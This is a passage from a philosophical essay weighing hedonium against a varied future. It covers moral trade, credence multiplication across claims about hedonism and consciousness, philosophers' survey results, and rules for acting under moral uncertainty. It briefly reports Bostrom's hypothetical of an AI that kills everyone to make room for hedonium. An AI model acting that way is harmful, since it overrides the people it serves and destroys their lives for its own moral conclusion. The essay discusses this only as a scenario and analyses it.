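Pearce expects the answers to differ. He thinks most people wouldn't care if someone planned to convert an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium. He therefore suggests a compromise in which hedonium spreads only outside the regions where people live, leaving an "island (or archipelago)" for minds that enjoy a milder, varying bliss. He calls the plan theoretically inelegant but workable. Pearce doesn't think he has a duty to carry it out. He thinks classical utilitarianism requires replacing a blissful civilization with hedonium, but he writes on HedWeb that his own negative utilitarianism does not.

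Bostrom proposed sparing the Milky Way for a different reason. In the passage of *Superintelligence* that Haggstrom quotes, he worries that an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right might kill everyone to make room for hedonium if hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be correct. He admits that sparing one galaxy would mean not always putting morality first, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

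Haggstrom compares the appeal to small fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. His objection assumes that one programmer can choose freely between total conversion and the preserve. A hedonist who faces opposition does not have that choice. By offering to leave the Milky Way alone, she would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, so the offer is worth making if it raises her chance of getting the others by even a few parts in a hundred billion. If it raised that chance from 50 percent to 51 percent, she would gain about 200 million galaxies in expectation and lose about half a galaxy.

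The preserve may also be larger than many people need. The median ideal civilization in the survey had 1.5 million people, who would fit in one city. But people who want only a small civilization may still care what fills the rest of the universe, in which case no preserve would satisfy them.

### When moral views can trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats arrangements like these as moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that improve the outcome by everyone's standards. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians use all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine, even if its share of the universe was much smaller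 than the other's.

To see where the gains come from, suppose hedonists and everyone else each control half of every galaxy. Let 1 be the value each side would get if it controlled everything. If the others care only about the Milky Way, they can trade their half of all the distant galaxies for the hedonists' half of the Milky Way. The others' value then rises from 0.5 to 1, and the hedonists' from 0.5 to almost 1.

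If both sides instead value every galaxy equally, no such exchange helps both, because each galaxy the hedonists gain is worth as much to them as it was to the people who gave it up. Forethought thinks that trade between views of this kind will usually achieve little unless the two sides can find a "hybrid good" that both value. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

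| What the others value | Value before trade (others; hedonists) | Value after the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way alone | 0.5; 0.5 | 1; almost 1 |
| Every galaxy, with no hybrid | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| Every galaxy, with a hybrid that gives each side 80 percent of its ideal | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.8; 0.8 |

A hybrid creates gains only if the shares of their ideals that the two sides get add up to more than 1. If blissful and wise beings needed a thousand times as many resources per unit of pleasure as hedonium, hedonists would get a share of only 0.001 and would do better to keep half the resources for hedonium. Hedonists who disagree about whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude might find it easier to trade with each other. If minds with both the feeling and the attitude needed only slightly more resources than minds with one, each side would get nearly all of its ideal.

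The table's first row assumes that people who want the Milky Way don't mind what happens elsewhere. Suppose instead that they count each distant galaxy of hedonium as a loss equal to one 20-billionth of the Milky Way's value to them. The exchange gives them the other half of the Milky Way, worth 0.5, but adds ten billion galaxies of hedonium, a loss of 0.5, so they gain nothing. Trade therefore depends on whether Pearce is right about people's indifference, and on whether those who do mind would mind 20 billion galaxies much more than one.

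People's wants may also grow with their wealth. Forethought expects a technologically advanced society to be millions or even billions of times richer than ours. Once people have all the comforts they can use, they may turn to things they would always like more of, such as galaxies or shrines to themselves. Someone might want as many blissful copies of herself as possible, and would then compete with the hedonists for the same matter.

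Bargaining could leave everyone worse off if some people make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. A total hedonist would be an easy target, because she cares about every mind that anyone could create and torment. If suffering takes fewer resources to produce than bliss, or matters more, carrying out a few threats could destroy much of the value gained from trade.

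Trade also requires that minorities have something to bargain with. A majority could vote to ban hedonium everywhere, even if most voters cared little about distant galaxies and the hedonists cared enormously. Forethought adds that timing can matter as much as the voting rule. People today might give up their claims to galaxies they will never see in exchange for wealth and security, but once everyone is rich, hedonists may have little left to offer them.

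## How many claims must hold for the bet on bliss to pay

A hedonist who gained control of most of the galaxies through bargaining could still waste them. The machines she built might feel nothing, or they might feel bliss and still be a poor use of the matter. Hedonium is the best use of resources for the reasons hedonists give only if four claims are all true.

1. Hedonism is true.
2. The state that the engineers produce is a pleasure, on the correct account of what pleasure is.
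3. The material running that state feels it.
4. Every copy counts in full.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What hedonium is worth if only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Moral | Anything from nothing to the most possible, depending on the true theory |
| The state is a pleasure | Mainly about minds | Nothing, to a hedonist |
| The material feels it | About minds | Nothing, to a hedonist |
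| Every copy counts in full | Both | Perhaps no more than one experience, or a limited amount |

The second claim is partly moral, because a hedonist who accepts that blissful feelings and pleased attitudes both exist still has to decide which is good. The fourth claim raises a question about minds and a moral question: whether identical brains have separate experiences, and whether each experience adds as much value as the last.

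### Multiplying the credences

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To find how confident she should be that all four claims are true, a person can multiply her credences in them, provided that each one after the first is conditional. This means that she asks how likely the claim is if the earlier claims are true. With *H* for hedonism, *A* for the account of pleasure, *C* for consciousness and *D* for duplicates, the rule is

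P(all four) = P(*H*) × P(*A* | *H*) × P(*C* | *H*, *A*) × P(*D* | *H*, *A*, *C*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that she gives hedonism 0.2 and the other three claims 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Then

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03.

She thinks each of the last three claims is at least as likely to be true as false, but she gives only a 3 percent chance that all four are true. Even if she were certain of hedonism, that chance would be only 15 percent. The case for hedonium therefore depends on more than hedonism, though a low probability need not settle the choice if enough is at stake.

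The next table varies the numbers, which are all invented.

| Outlook | *H* | *A* | *C* | *D* | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| More doubtful about hedonism | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0075 |
| Nearly sure of hedonism | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.135 |
| Doubtful about everything | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0036 |
| Hopeful about everything | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.288 |

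The last result is 80 times the one above it, although neither outlook is extreme. The method shows how moderate doubts accumulate, but not how much doubt is warranted.

A critic could lower the result just by listing more claims. She could split the fourth claim into two parts, that identical brains must have separate experiences and that each experience must add full value. If she gives the first part a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.75 assuming the first, the product is still 0.6. But if she cautiously gives each part 0.6, the product falls to 0.36 and the overall result to 0.018.

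The 3 percent also leaves out other ways in which hedonium could be best. A pluralist who adds up goods without limit may rank it first, and so may a desire theorist if the minds want their bliss. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that hedonium is best if hedonism is false. Her credence that hedonism is false is 80 percent, so this adds 4 percentage points and brings the total to 7 percent, more than half of which comes from theories other than hedonism.

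Engineers could improve some of the odds, though no design could make hedonism more likely to be true. They could give every mind both a blissful feeling and the attitude of being pleased about it, and vary the minds slightly so that no two were exact duplicates. These changes would produce somewhat less bliss per unit of resources, but if they raised the second credence to 0.9 and the fourth to 0.7, the result would rise from 0.03 to 0.063.

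### What philosophers believe

Replacing the invented numbers with expert opinion would be useful. The best-known source is the survey of professional philosophers that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran in October and November 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the shares can total more than 100 percent.

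| Question | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of well-being | 967 | Objective list 53.15%; desire satisfaction 18.61%; hedonism or experientialism 12.72%; other 24.82% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | 1,642 | No 76.9%; yes 13.3% |
| Theory of consciousness | 1,020 | Functionalism 33.04%; dualism 21.96%; identity theory 13.33%; panpsychism 7.55%; eliminativism 4.51%; other 29.12% |
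| Are some future AI systems conscious? | 1,092 | Yes 39.19%; no 26.83% |

An earlier survey, in 2009, included none of these questions, so the figures can't show a trend. They also predate the language models now in wide use, which may have changed some philosophers' minds about machines.

The figure of 12.72 percent probably overstates support for hedonism. Experientialists think that only experiences affect well-being, but some of them value more than pleasure. Willem van der Deijl, for instance, thinks experiences of novelty and self-understanding are good in themselves. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* illustrates the difference with a case in which God is about to take away all your experience, then relents and takes away only its pleasantness and unpleasantness. You could still smell coffee, remember a panda at the zoo and suddenly see the solution to a problem. This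 seems much better than having no experience at all, and an experientialist can agree, but a hedonist has to say that it is no better for you.

The experience machine question is also a poor measure of hedonism, because people can refuse to enter for reasons unrelated to their own well-being. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* suggests that it might have been better to ask whether entering would be rational.

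Several theories of consciousness leave open whether hedonium would feel anything. Functionalists think a state is a feeling because of what it does, not what it is made of, so a computer with the right organization could feel. Identity theorists think feelings are brain states, in which case silicon might feel nothing. Dualists think consciousness is something beyond the physical world, which leaves open which machines have it. Panpsychists think even the simplest matter has some form of consciousness, but that doesn't guarantee that a computer's parts together make one blissful mind. Eliminativists deny that consciousness, as people usually understand it, exists.

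Even exact shares of hedonists and functionalists would not be probabilities, because a share measures how many people favor a view, not how confident they are. Suppose 13 percent of philosophers give hedonism a credence of 0.8 and the rest give it 0.1. Their average credence is then 0.19. If the rest give it only 0.01, the average is 0.11, but the share favoring hedonism is still 13 percent.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative. The organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, nearly all of them in English-speaking countries or publishing in English, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. Philosophers who studied the same books with the same teachers do not provide independent evidence. Expert opinion is evidence only if the experts tend to get things right, and the organizers themselves say it is unclear whether philosophers do.

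The survey is still useful for checking extreme confidence. Anyone certain of hedonism should be able to explain why most of the philosophers who answered favor other views. Sinhababu tries to do this by arguing that most moral beliefs come from unreliable sources. Anyone who gives hedonism a one-in-a-million chance should be able to explain why about 120 of those philosophers were drawn to it or to a closely related view. Opinion on consciousness is divided enough that a builder shouldn't take the third claim for granted.

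### When one claim makes another more likely

People often form their views about ethics and about minds separately. Someone might give hedonism a probability of 0.2 after thinking about well-being, and conscious machines a probability of 0.5 after thinking about brains. Multiplying the two gives the probability of both only if learning that hedonism was true would not change the probability she gives to conscious machines.

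Someone who likes simple theories might be drawn to both hedonism and functionalism. Among philosophers, a stronger interest in numeracy predicts both physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. If someone's credence that the hardware feels bliss is 0.8 assuming hedonism, the product of their credences rises from 0.03 to 0.048.

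Other hedonists might be less confident about machines than their opponents are. Someone who accepts hedonism because introspection reveals that pleasure is good may also think it reveals something no description of a computer could capture. If this lowers her credence that hardware can feel to 0.25, the product is 0.015.

Views about minds and morality were correlated in the survey. Dualists about consciousness were more likely to believe in moral facts outside the natural world, with a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The organizers' list of the strongest correlations includes none between hedonism and a theory of consciousness, though a weaker one may exist. But a correlation between people's beliefs isn't always a reason to treat one belief as evidence for the other. If someone holds two beliefs because she has a taste for simplicity, the truth of one may be no evidence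 for the other, and she might need to lower her confidence in both.

The second and third claims are more directly connected. It is easiest to count bliss that is about nothing as a pleasure if a pleasure is just a feeling, whatever it does, but easiest to count machines as conscious if feelings depend on what a state does. A person can believe both, since a state's role might produce its feel, but her reasons for believing one may weaken her confidence in the other. If her credence in the third claim falls from 0.5 to 0.3 once she assumes the second, the product is 0.018.

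Philosophers also defend several of these claims together. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. This is close to hedonism, though it doesn't imply that pleasure is the only good. Like Feldman, he also thinks that all pleasure is about something. Accepting both claims would make someone more confident that feeling pleasure matters, but less confident that objectless bliss is a pleasure.

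Separate credences therefore leave the answer very uncertain. If we know only that a person gives the four claims individual credences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, her credence that all four are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It would be 0.2 if she thought hedonism could be true only if the other three claims were too.

### Claims that the varied future needs too

It would be unfair to hold the consciousness claim against hedonium if the alternative depends on it as well. A varied future spread across 20 billion galaxies might consist mostly of digital people, because they could take fewer resources to support than biological ones. If no computer can feel anything, their universe would be as empty of experience as one full of failed hedonium. To compare the two plans, we should assume that computers can feel and look at what hedonium needs in addition. With the illustrative numbers, that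 is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06,

which is twice the original result.

Most people would agree that digital people need consciousness for their lives to be worth anything to them. In another case from *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, you permanently lose all experience, but your body lives for 900 years and writes a book that transforms philosophy. This doesn't seem good for you.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree, because on many theories a system's desires depend on how it tends to act, not on what it feels. They describe a simulated town called Smallville, where one software agent had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It met all the other residents, invited them and asked what activities they would like. If that agent wanted the party, perhaps the party's success benefited it, whether or not it felt anything.

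Suppose a person gives this view a 20 percent chance if computers can't feel. She then thinks a digital varied future has a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 chance of benefiting somebody, while hedonium has a 0.5 chance of feeling anything. So the consciousness claim counts only slightly against hedonium relative to the varied future, unless she finds unfelt well-being quite plausible.

The bet on hedonium may also depend on a stronger claim about consciousness than a bet on digital people does. Stripped-down hedonium would lack the brain's organization, which a digital copy of a human brain would keep. If a state is pleasure partly because of its role in learning and choosing, a functionalist could think that the digital person feels pleasure but the stripped-down mind does not. If she gives the simpler mind a 0.8 chance of feeling bliss, assuming a full digital person can, the 0.06 falls to 0.048.

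The second claim, about the nature of pleasure, is a problem almost only for objectless bliss. Digital people modeled on us would have pleasant feelings, be pleased about things and want their pleasant sensations to continue, so they would have pleasures on any of the main accounts. They would also have the capacity for pleasure, which Smithies says well-being requires. The claim about copies hardly affects them either, because their lives would differ from one another.

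The comparison changes if the varied future consists of biological people. Nobody seriously doubts that such people would be conscious, so the whole 0.5 would count against digital hedonium. A builder could instead make hedonium out of living neurons, since the definition doesn't require a computer. That hedonium would be more likely to feel something, but it might produce much less pleasure per unit of resources.

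A fair test should also apply the same standard to both futures. The varied future, too, looks unlikely to be the best possible use of resources. For it to be the best, there must be goods other than pleasure, they must combine in a way that stops bliss from outweighing the rest, and digital people must be conscious. If a person gives these claims probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.175, and she might still doubt that this particular mix of lives is the best one. But the varied future can be good without being the best. Its people are happy, so even a hedonist thinks it has some value as long as they are conscious, while stripped-down hedonium may have no value if its makers are wrong about what pleasure is.

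### One material or several

A builder who wants the most pleasure per unit of resources has a reason to use the same hardware everywhere. If that hardware can't feel anything, the project produces no pleasure anywhere. Using several kinds of hardware would make total failure less likely, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

Suppose design A has a 0.6 chance of feeling bliss and design B has a 0.5 chance, and that their bliss would be equally great if they felt it.

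| Plan | Expected share of resources that feel bliss | Chance that nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| Design A everywhere | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Half A and half B, with independent chances | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Half A and half B, where B works only if A does | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The third row could describe two kinds of computer chip. If chips can't feel, a hundred different kinds would all fail, but mixing chips with living neurons gives some protection. By contrast, if ten designs each had an independent 0.5 chance of working, the chance of all ten failing would be only about one in a thousand.

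A hedonist who maximizes expected pleasure would still use design A everywhere, because 0.6 is more than 0.55. Mixing appeals to someone who would give up some expected pleasure to avoid a universe without feeling, or who thinks each additional galaxy of bliss adds less value than the last.

If digital people all ran on one kind of chip, a single mistake about consciousness could also mean that none of them felt anything. Giving them different languages, careers and friendships would not reduce this risk. A varied future is safer only if its inhabitants are also made of different things, for example if some are biological. Builders could not rely on digital people to reveal the mistake, because an exact simulation of a person would report being happy whether or not it felt anything. If better theories of consciousness are possible, the safest plan may be to wait for them before converting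 most galaxies, and accept losing the bliss those galaxies could have produced in the meantime.

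## Choosing when theories disagree about the stakes

Even a builder who knew which machines could feel would have to choose between hedonium and the varied future without knowing whether hedonism is true. Her choice should depend on both her credence in hedonism and how much she would lose by being wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Charlie, who firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to the objective-list theory. He can enter an experience machine that would make his life feel slightly more pleasant, but he would have to give up real friendships and achievements. They think he should stay out even if hedonism is true, because he would gain only a little pleasure and could lose a great deal if he is wrong.

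They turn this reasoning into a rule. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence:

EC(*A*) = *p*₁ × CW₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × CW₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ × CWₙ(*A*),

where *p*ᵢ is the person's credence in theory *i* and CWᵢ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Suppose Charlie gives hedonism 0.9 and the objective-list theory 0.1, and the machine gains him 1 unit on hedonism but costs him 50 on the objective-list theory. Compared with staying out, it scores (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 50) = −4.1.

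The main argument for the rule is that we already treat uncertainty about facts this way. It doesn't seem to matter that moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. The same is true of the thousandth digit of π, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. People also often don't know which kind of uncertainty they have. A woman may doubt whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens feel or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat one. Someone who doubts that objectless bliss is a pleasure may not know which kind of uncertainty they have either.

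The analogy with a bet is weakest on the point the rule most depends on, a common unit of value. A dollar is worth the same whichever way a bet turns out, but to calculate the sum, Charlie has to assume that a unit on hedonism equals a unit on the objective-list theory. One improvement can be twice as large as another on a theory without the size of the theory's unit being fixed, since multiplying all its figures by ten leaves its recommendations unchanged. The rule therefore requires an intertheoretic comparison, a way to compare how much is at stake on each theory.

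### The break-even point

We score futures under each view on the earlier scale, where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Suppose the builder's credence in hedonism is 0.2. Under hedonism, hedonium has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, the product of the earlier illustrative credences that it is pleasure, that the material feels it and that every copy counts. The varied future scores 0.001. Under the other views taken together, hedonium scores 0.01 and the varied future 0.5. Let *K* be how many times larger the gap between extinction and the best future is under hedonism than under the other views.

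| View | Credence | Hedonium | Varied future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.2 | 0.15*K* | 0.001*K* |
| All other views | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.03*K* + 0.008 | 0.0002*K* + 0.4 |

The two futures tie when *K* is about 13 (0.0298*K* = 0.392). If the stakes are equal (*K* = 1), the varied future wins by 0.40 to 0.04. If *K* is 100, hedonium wins by 3.0 to 0.42.

Changing the other numbers moves the break-even point less than one might expect. Even if the varied future were the best possible on every view except hedonism, hedonium would be the better choice once *K* passed 27. Lowering the credence in hedonism to 0.05 raises the break-even point to about 62, and lowering it to 0.01 raises it to about 326. Philosophers' credences in hedonism might differ by a factor of ten or twenty, but estimates of *K* can differ by a factor of billions, as the next few examples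 illustrate, so most of the dispute about what to build is about *K*.

The example is greatly simplified. It groups all the other views together, though some of them rank hedonium first, and it treats hedonium as worthless to a hedonist unless all three remaining claims are true. It also assumes that the people in the varied future are certainly conscious. If they were digital and had only a 0.5 chance of being conscious, the break-even point would fall to about 6. Finally, it treats a future's value as the only reason to choose it and ignores the rights of anyone who objects.

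### Ways to set the ratio

One proposal is to assume that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. That makes *K* equal to 1, so hedonium is the better choice only if credence in hedonism is above about 0.77. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* rejects this method because it makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a theory that values every galaxy equally, the best future became over a billion times better. To keep the gap the same size, we would have to give each galaxy less than a billionth of its previous value, which seems absurd.

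The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a similar method, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have a further objection to it. Suppose a woman is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. Lockhart's method treats one lie under the second theory as being as bad as those ten billion lives under the first, so even her 1 percent confidence is enough to rule out lying to a murderer to save her family.

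One approach is to equalize the variance of the theories' scores, which measures how far each theory's scores spread around their average. Supporters argue that this gives each theory an equal say. A theory that scored every option the same would never affect a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. That distance is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

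To apply this to hedonium, suppose that on the other views half of all possible futures score 0 and nearly all the rest score 0.5, so that the standard deviation is about 0.25. On hedonism, suppose hedonium scores 1 and everything else close to 0. If a fraction *f* of possible futures are hedonium, the standard deviation on hedonism is about √*f*, so equal variance requires

*K* ≈ 0.25 / √*f*.

If one future in a hundred is hedonium, *K* is about 2.5 and the varied future wins, but if only one in ten thousand is, *K* is about 25 and hedonium wins. The builder could therefore change the verdict by listing every slightly different varied society as a separate possibility, which makes hedonium rarer and gives hedonism more influence over whether to build it.

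MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend equal variance only for theories that can't be compared. They doubt that it gives the right comparison between theories that can be. Their example is a man who stops believing in the value of art, then in the value of other people's welfare, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally think that less was at stake each time. Under equal variance, the stakes would stay the same until he gave up his last value, then fall to zero.

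The remaining method is to compare theories in pairs and look for something they agree about. Abel isn't sure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both are good, but he is certain how he would trade one against the other if both were. He can use that exchange rate to compare a theory on which only pleasure counts with one on which only accomplishment does. Beth is equally unsure what is good, but she thinks the two would be incomparable if both had value, so she has no exchange rate to use.

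A builder like Abel might assume that hedonism and its rivals agree about the value of pleasure in ordinary happy lives. In the earlier example, one unit of resources yields either 1,000 units of pleasure as hedonium or a rich life worth 1 unit on hedonism and 4 on the rival views. The varied future scores 0.5 on those views, so their best future is worth 8. *K* is then 1,000 / 8 = 125, and hedonium is easily the better choice. For *K* to fall to 13, the rich life would have to be worth about 38 times as much as the pleasure in it on the rival views.

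But two theories can agree about several cases, and each case can give a different ratio between their units. Utilitarians and prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, agree that treating two similar patients is twice as good as treating one. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length in years. Treating one more 16-year-old is then worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Treating one more 64-year-old is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If we match the theories on the 16-year-olds, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units, but if we match them on the 64-year-olds, it equals about 17. The same problem arises if a rival of hedonism multiplies goods together. Extra pleasure is then worth much more in a life rich in friendship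 than in a lonely one, so *K* depends on whose pleasure we use for the match.

### Being unsure of the ratio itself

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, somewhat like mass, and that all theories share one scale. A version of hedonism on which everything matters twice as much is then a separate theory. Finding the right *K* means deciding which versions deserve the most credence, and they think we should decide this as we decide other moral questions, using intuitions about cases and more general arguments.

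A builder who takes this advice will probably have several possible values of *K*. Suppose she gives a 90 percent chance to *K* = 1 and a 10 percent chance to *K* = 1,000. The average is about 101, so hedonium scores higher, roughly 3.0 to 0.42, even though she thinks *K* is very likely far below the break-even point.

She gets the opposite answer if she fixes the unit on hedonism and treats the size of the other views' stakes as uncertain. Their stakes are then either equal to hedonism's or a thousandth as large, with an average of 0.9001. The varied future scores 0.36 and hedonium 0.037, although only the theory used to set the unit has changed. A universal scale would give her a way to average, but only if she could place each version of each theory on it, and intuitions about cases seem unlikely to be that precise.

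### A safe option and an ambitious one

Forethought works through a case in which changing how the theories are compared reverses the decision. A person divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. On the same scale as before, a good society confined to our solar system scores 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

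The safe option offers a 90 percent chance of the good society, 5 percent of the best future and 5 percent of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70 percent chance of the best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of the worst future.

| Assumption | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and the best future are equally far apart on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance is equal | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
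| Views match in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the third view determines the choice because its score of −10,000 makes even a 10 percent risk of the worst future unacceptable. In the last row, suffering is equally bad on the unlimited view and the third view. This requires multiplying all the unlimited view's scores by 10,000, which makes the chance of the best future valuable enough to outweigh the risk.

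The reversal depends on that 10 percent risk. If failure meant extinction instead of the worst future, the ambitious option would score 0.7 on the first assumption and beat the safe option there too. Hedonium that felt nothing would be this milder kind of failure. A builder who feared her machines might feel agony would be much closer to Forethought's original case.

Forethought draws no strong conclusions from the example, but argues that the gap between nothing and the best future is larger on unlimited views than on limited ones, under both the most plausible statistical method and the most plausible pairwise method. It argues that unlimited views should therefore have more influence, at least over choices between good futures. It also mentions the reply that people who accept an unlimited view, but don't yet know what the universe is like, should want that view to have the most influence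 in universes where they could create far more value than in ours. If so, the view should have little influence in our universe.

### When high stakes take over

The rule can be accused of fanaticism, meaning that it lets a theory that is almost certainly false determine everything because so much would be at stake if the theory were true. Suppose that all 20 billion galaxies matter equally under hedonism, that only one matters under its rivals, and that the best use of one galaxy has the same value under both. *K* is then 20 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, a credence in hedonism of about one in six billion would be enough for the rule to favor hedonium.

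The result depends heavily on where we match the theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, on which the best world has the highest average well-being. The total view will dominate nearly every real decision about population if we assume that the two agree about a world containing one person, but the average view will dominate if we assume that they agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

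Infinite stakes cause a worse problem for the rule. In another of their cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he gives 1 percent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the lie has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity. He should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, and the rule can't rank any of them.

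They reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would also outweigh every other consideration. They argue that any solution for factual uncertainty should also work for uncertainty about moral theories. That is a fair defense of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it leaves the builder without a solution for now.

A more useful answer, in this case, is that hedonism may not be the only theory with enormous stakes. An objective-list theorist can also value every galaxy equally and think friendship and knowledge are worth as much in the last galaxy as in the first. Suppose the builder moves 0.2 of her credence from the low-stakes views to a theory like this, with the same *K* as hedonism, on which hedonium scores 0.01 and the varied future 0.5. The totals become

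hedonium: 0.032*K* + 0.006

varied future: 0.1002*K* + 0.3.

The varied future is now the better choice however large *K* is. A credence of about 0.06 in the new theory would be enough to stop hedonism from determining the choice. High stakes therefore favor hedonium only if the people who reject it also think that additional galaxies stop adding value long before all of them are used, or if they are right that friendship matters but it matters far less than bliss would if hedonism were true.

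### Rules that don't compare stakes

Someone who finds *K* hopeless can choose a rule that doesn't use it. The table keeps hedonism at 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 equally among five rival theories that all prefer the varied future.

| Rule | Verdict if *K* is 1 | Verdict if *K* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Varied future | Hedonium |
| Follow the likeliest theory | Hedonium | Hedonium |
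| Choose the option most likely to be right | Varied future | Varied future |
| Parliament deciding by majority | Varied future | Varied future |
| Parliament deciding by lottery | 20 percent chance of hedonium | 20 percent chance of hedonium |
| Bargaining over resources | 20 percent of resources become hedonium | 20 percent of resources become hedonium |

The rule of following the likeliest theory favors hedonium here because hedonism has a credence of 0.2 and each rival has only 0.16. But if the builder split hedonism into a felt-quality version and an attitudinal version at 0.1 each, the rule would favor the varied future. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, answer that two versions count as one theory only if the person is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. Almost any difference could matter someday, so most versions would count as separate theories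 and nobody would have much credence in any of them. Under the rule, a person who gave 2 percent credence to utilitarianism and 1 percent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism would have to act as a utilitarian, even though she was almost sure that utilitarianism was false.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, since dividing a theory into versions doesn't change that likelihood. But under this rule, too, Charlie should enter the experience machine. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that both rules sometimes recommend a series of choices that turns out worse, on every theory the person takes seriously, than the opposite choices would have. He finds the same fault in equal variance, so a builder can't avoid it by returning to that method.

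According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the moral parliament in 2009. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. Under majority voting, the hedonists' 20 delegates out of 100 could lose every time. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favor proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so every delegate has something to trade. But if the delegates reached no deal, a lottery would decide what fills the universe, and the builder might have to carry out a plan she thought was probably a terrible mistake.

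### Bargaining among theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model bargaining between theories without a vote, using the Nash bargaining solution. To score a possible agreement, they take each theory's gain over what would happen without an agreement, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The agreement with the highest score is best. If there are two options, two theories that rank them in opposite orders, and each theory would get its worst result without an agreement, the solution is a lottery in which each option's probability equals the credence in the theory that prefers it.

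Multiplying all of a theory's figures by a thousand multiplies every product by the same factor, so the winner doesn't change. Bargaining therefore needs no *K*, and raising a theory's stakes can't make it dominate. The result does depend on what would happen without an agreement, and because the negotiators are imaginary, no fact settles that. If the default were a universe of varied lives, hedonism's rivals would lose from any change and could refuse every proposal. Hedonists could do the same if the default were hedonium.

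*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) proposes a natural default of dividing the person's resources among theories in proportion to their credences. If every theory's value is linear in resources and only our two futures are available, no trade helps both sides, so hedonism gets 4 billion of the 20 billion galaxies.

One argument for bargaining between moral theories starts from the intuition that a donor torn between two charities should divide her money, but it allows exceptions. Suppose she gives half to a group that helps people have children, because total utilitarianism may be true, and half to a group that distributes contraceptives, because it may be wrong to create anyone. The gifts cancel each other out. Both theories rank giving everything to malaria nets above this split, and bargaining between them leads to that choice.

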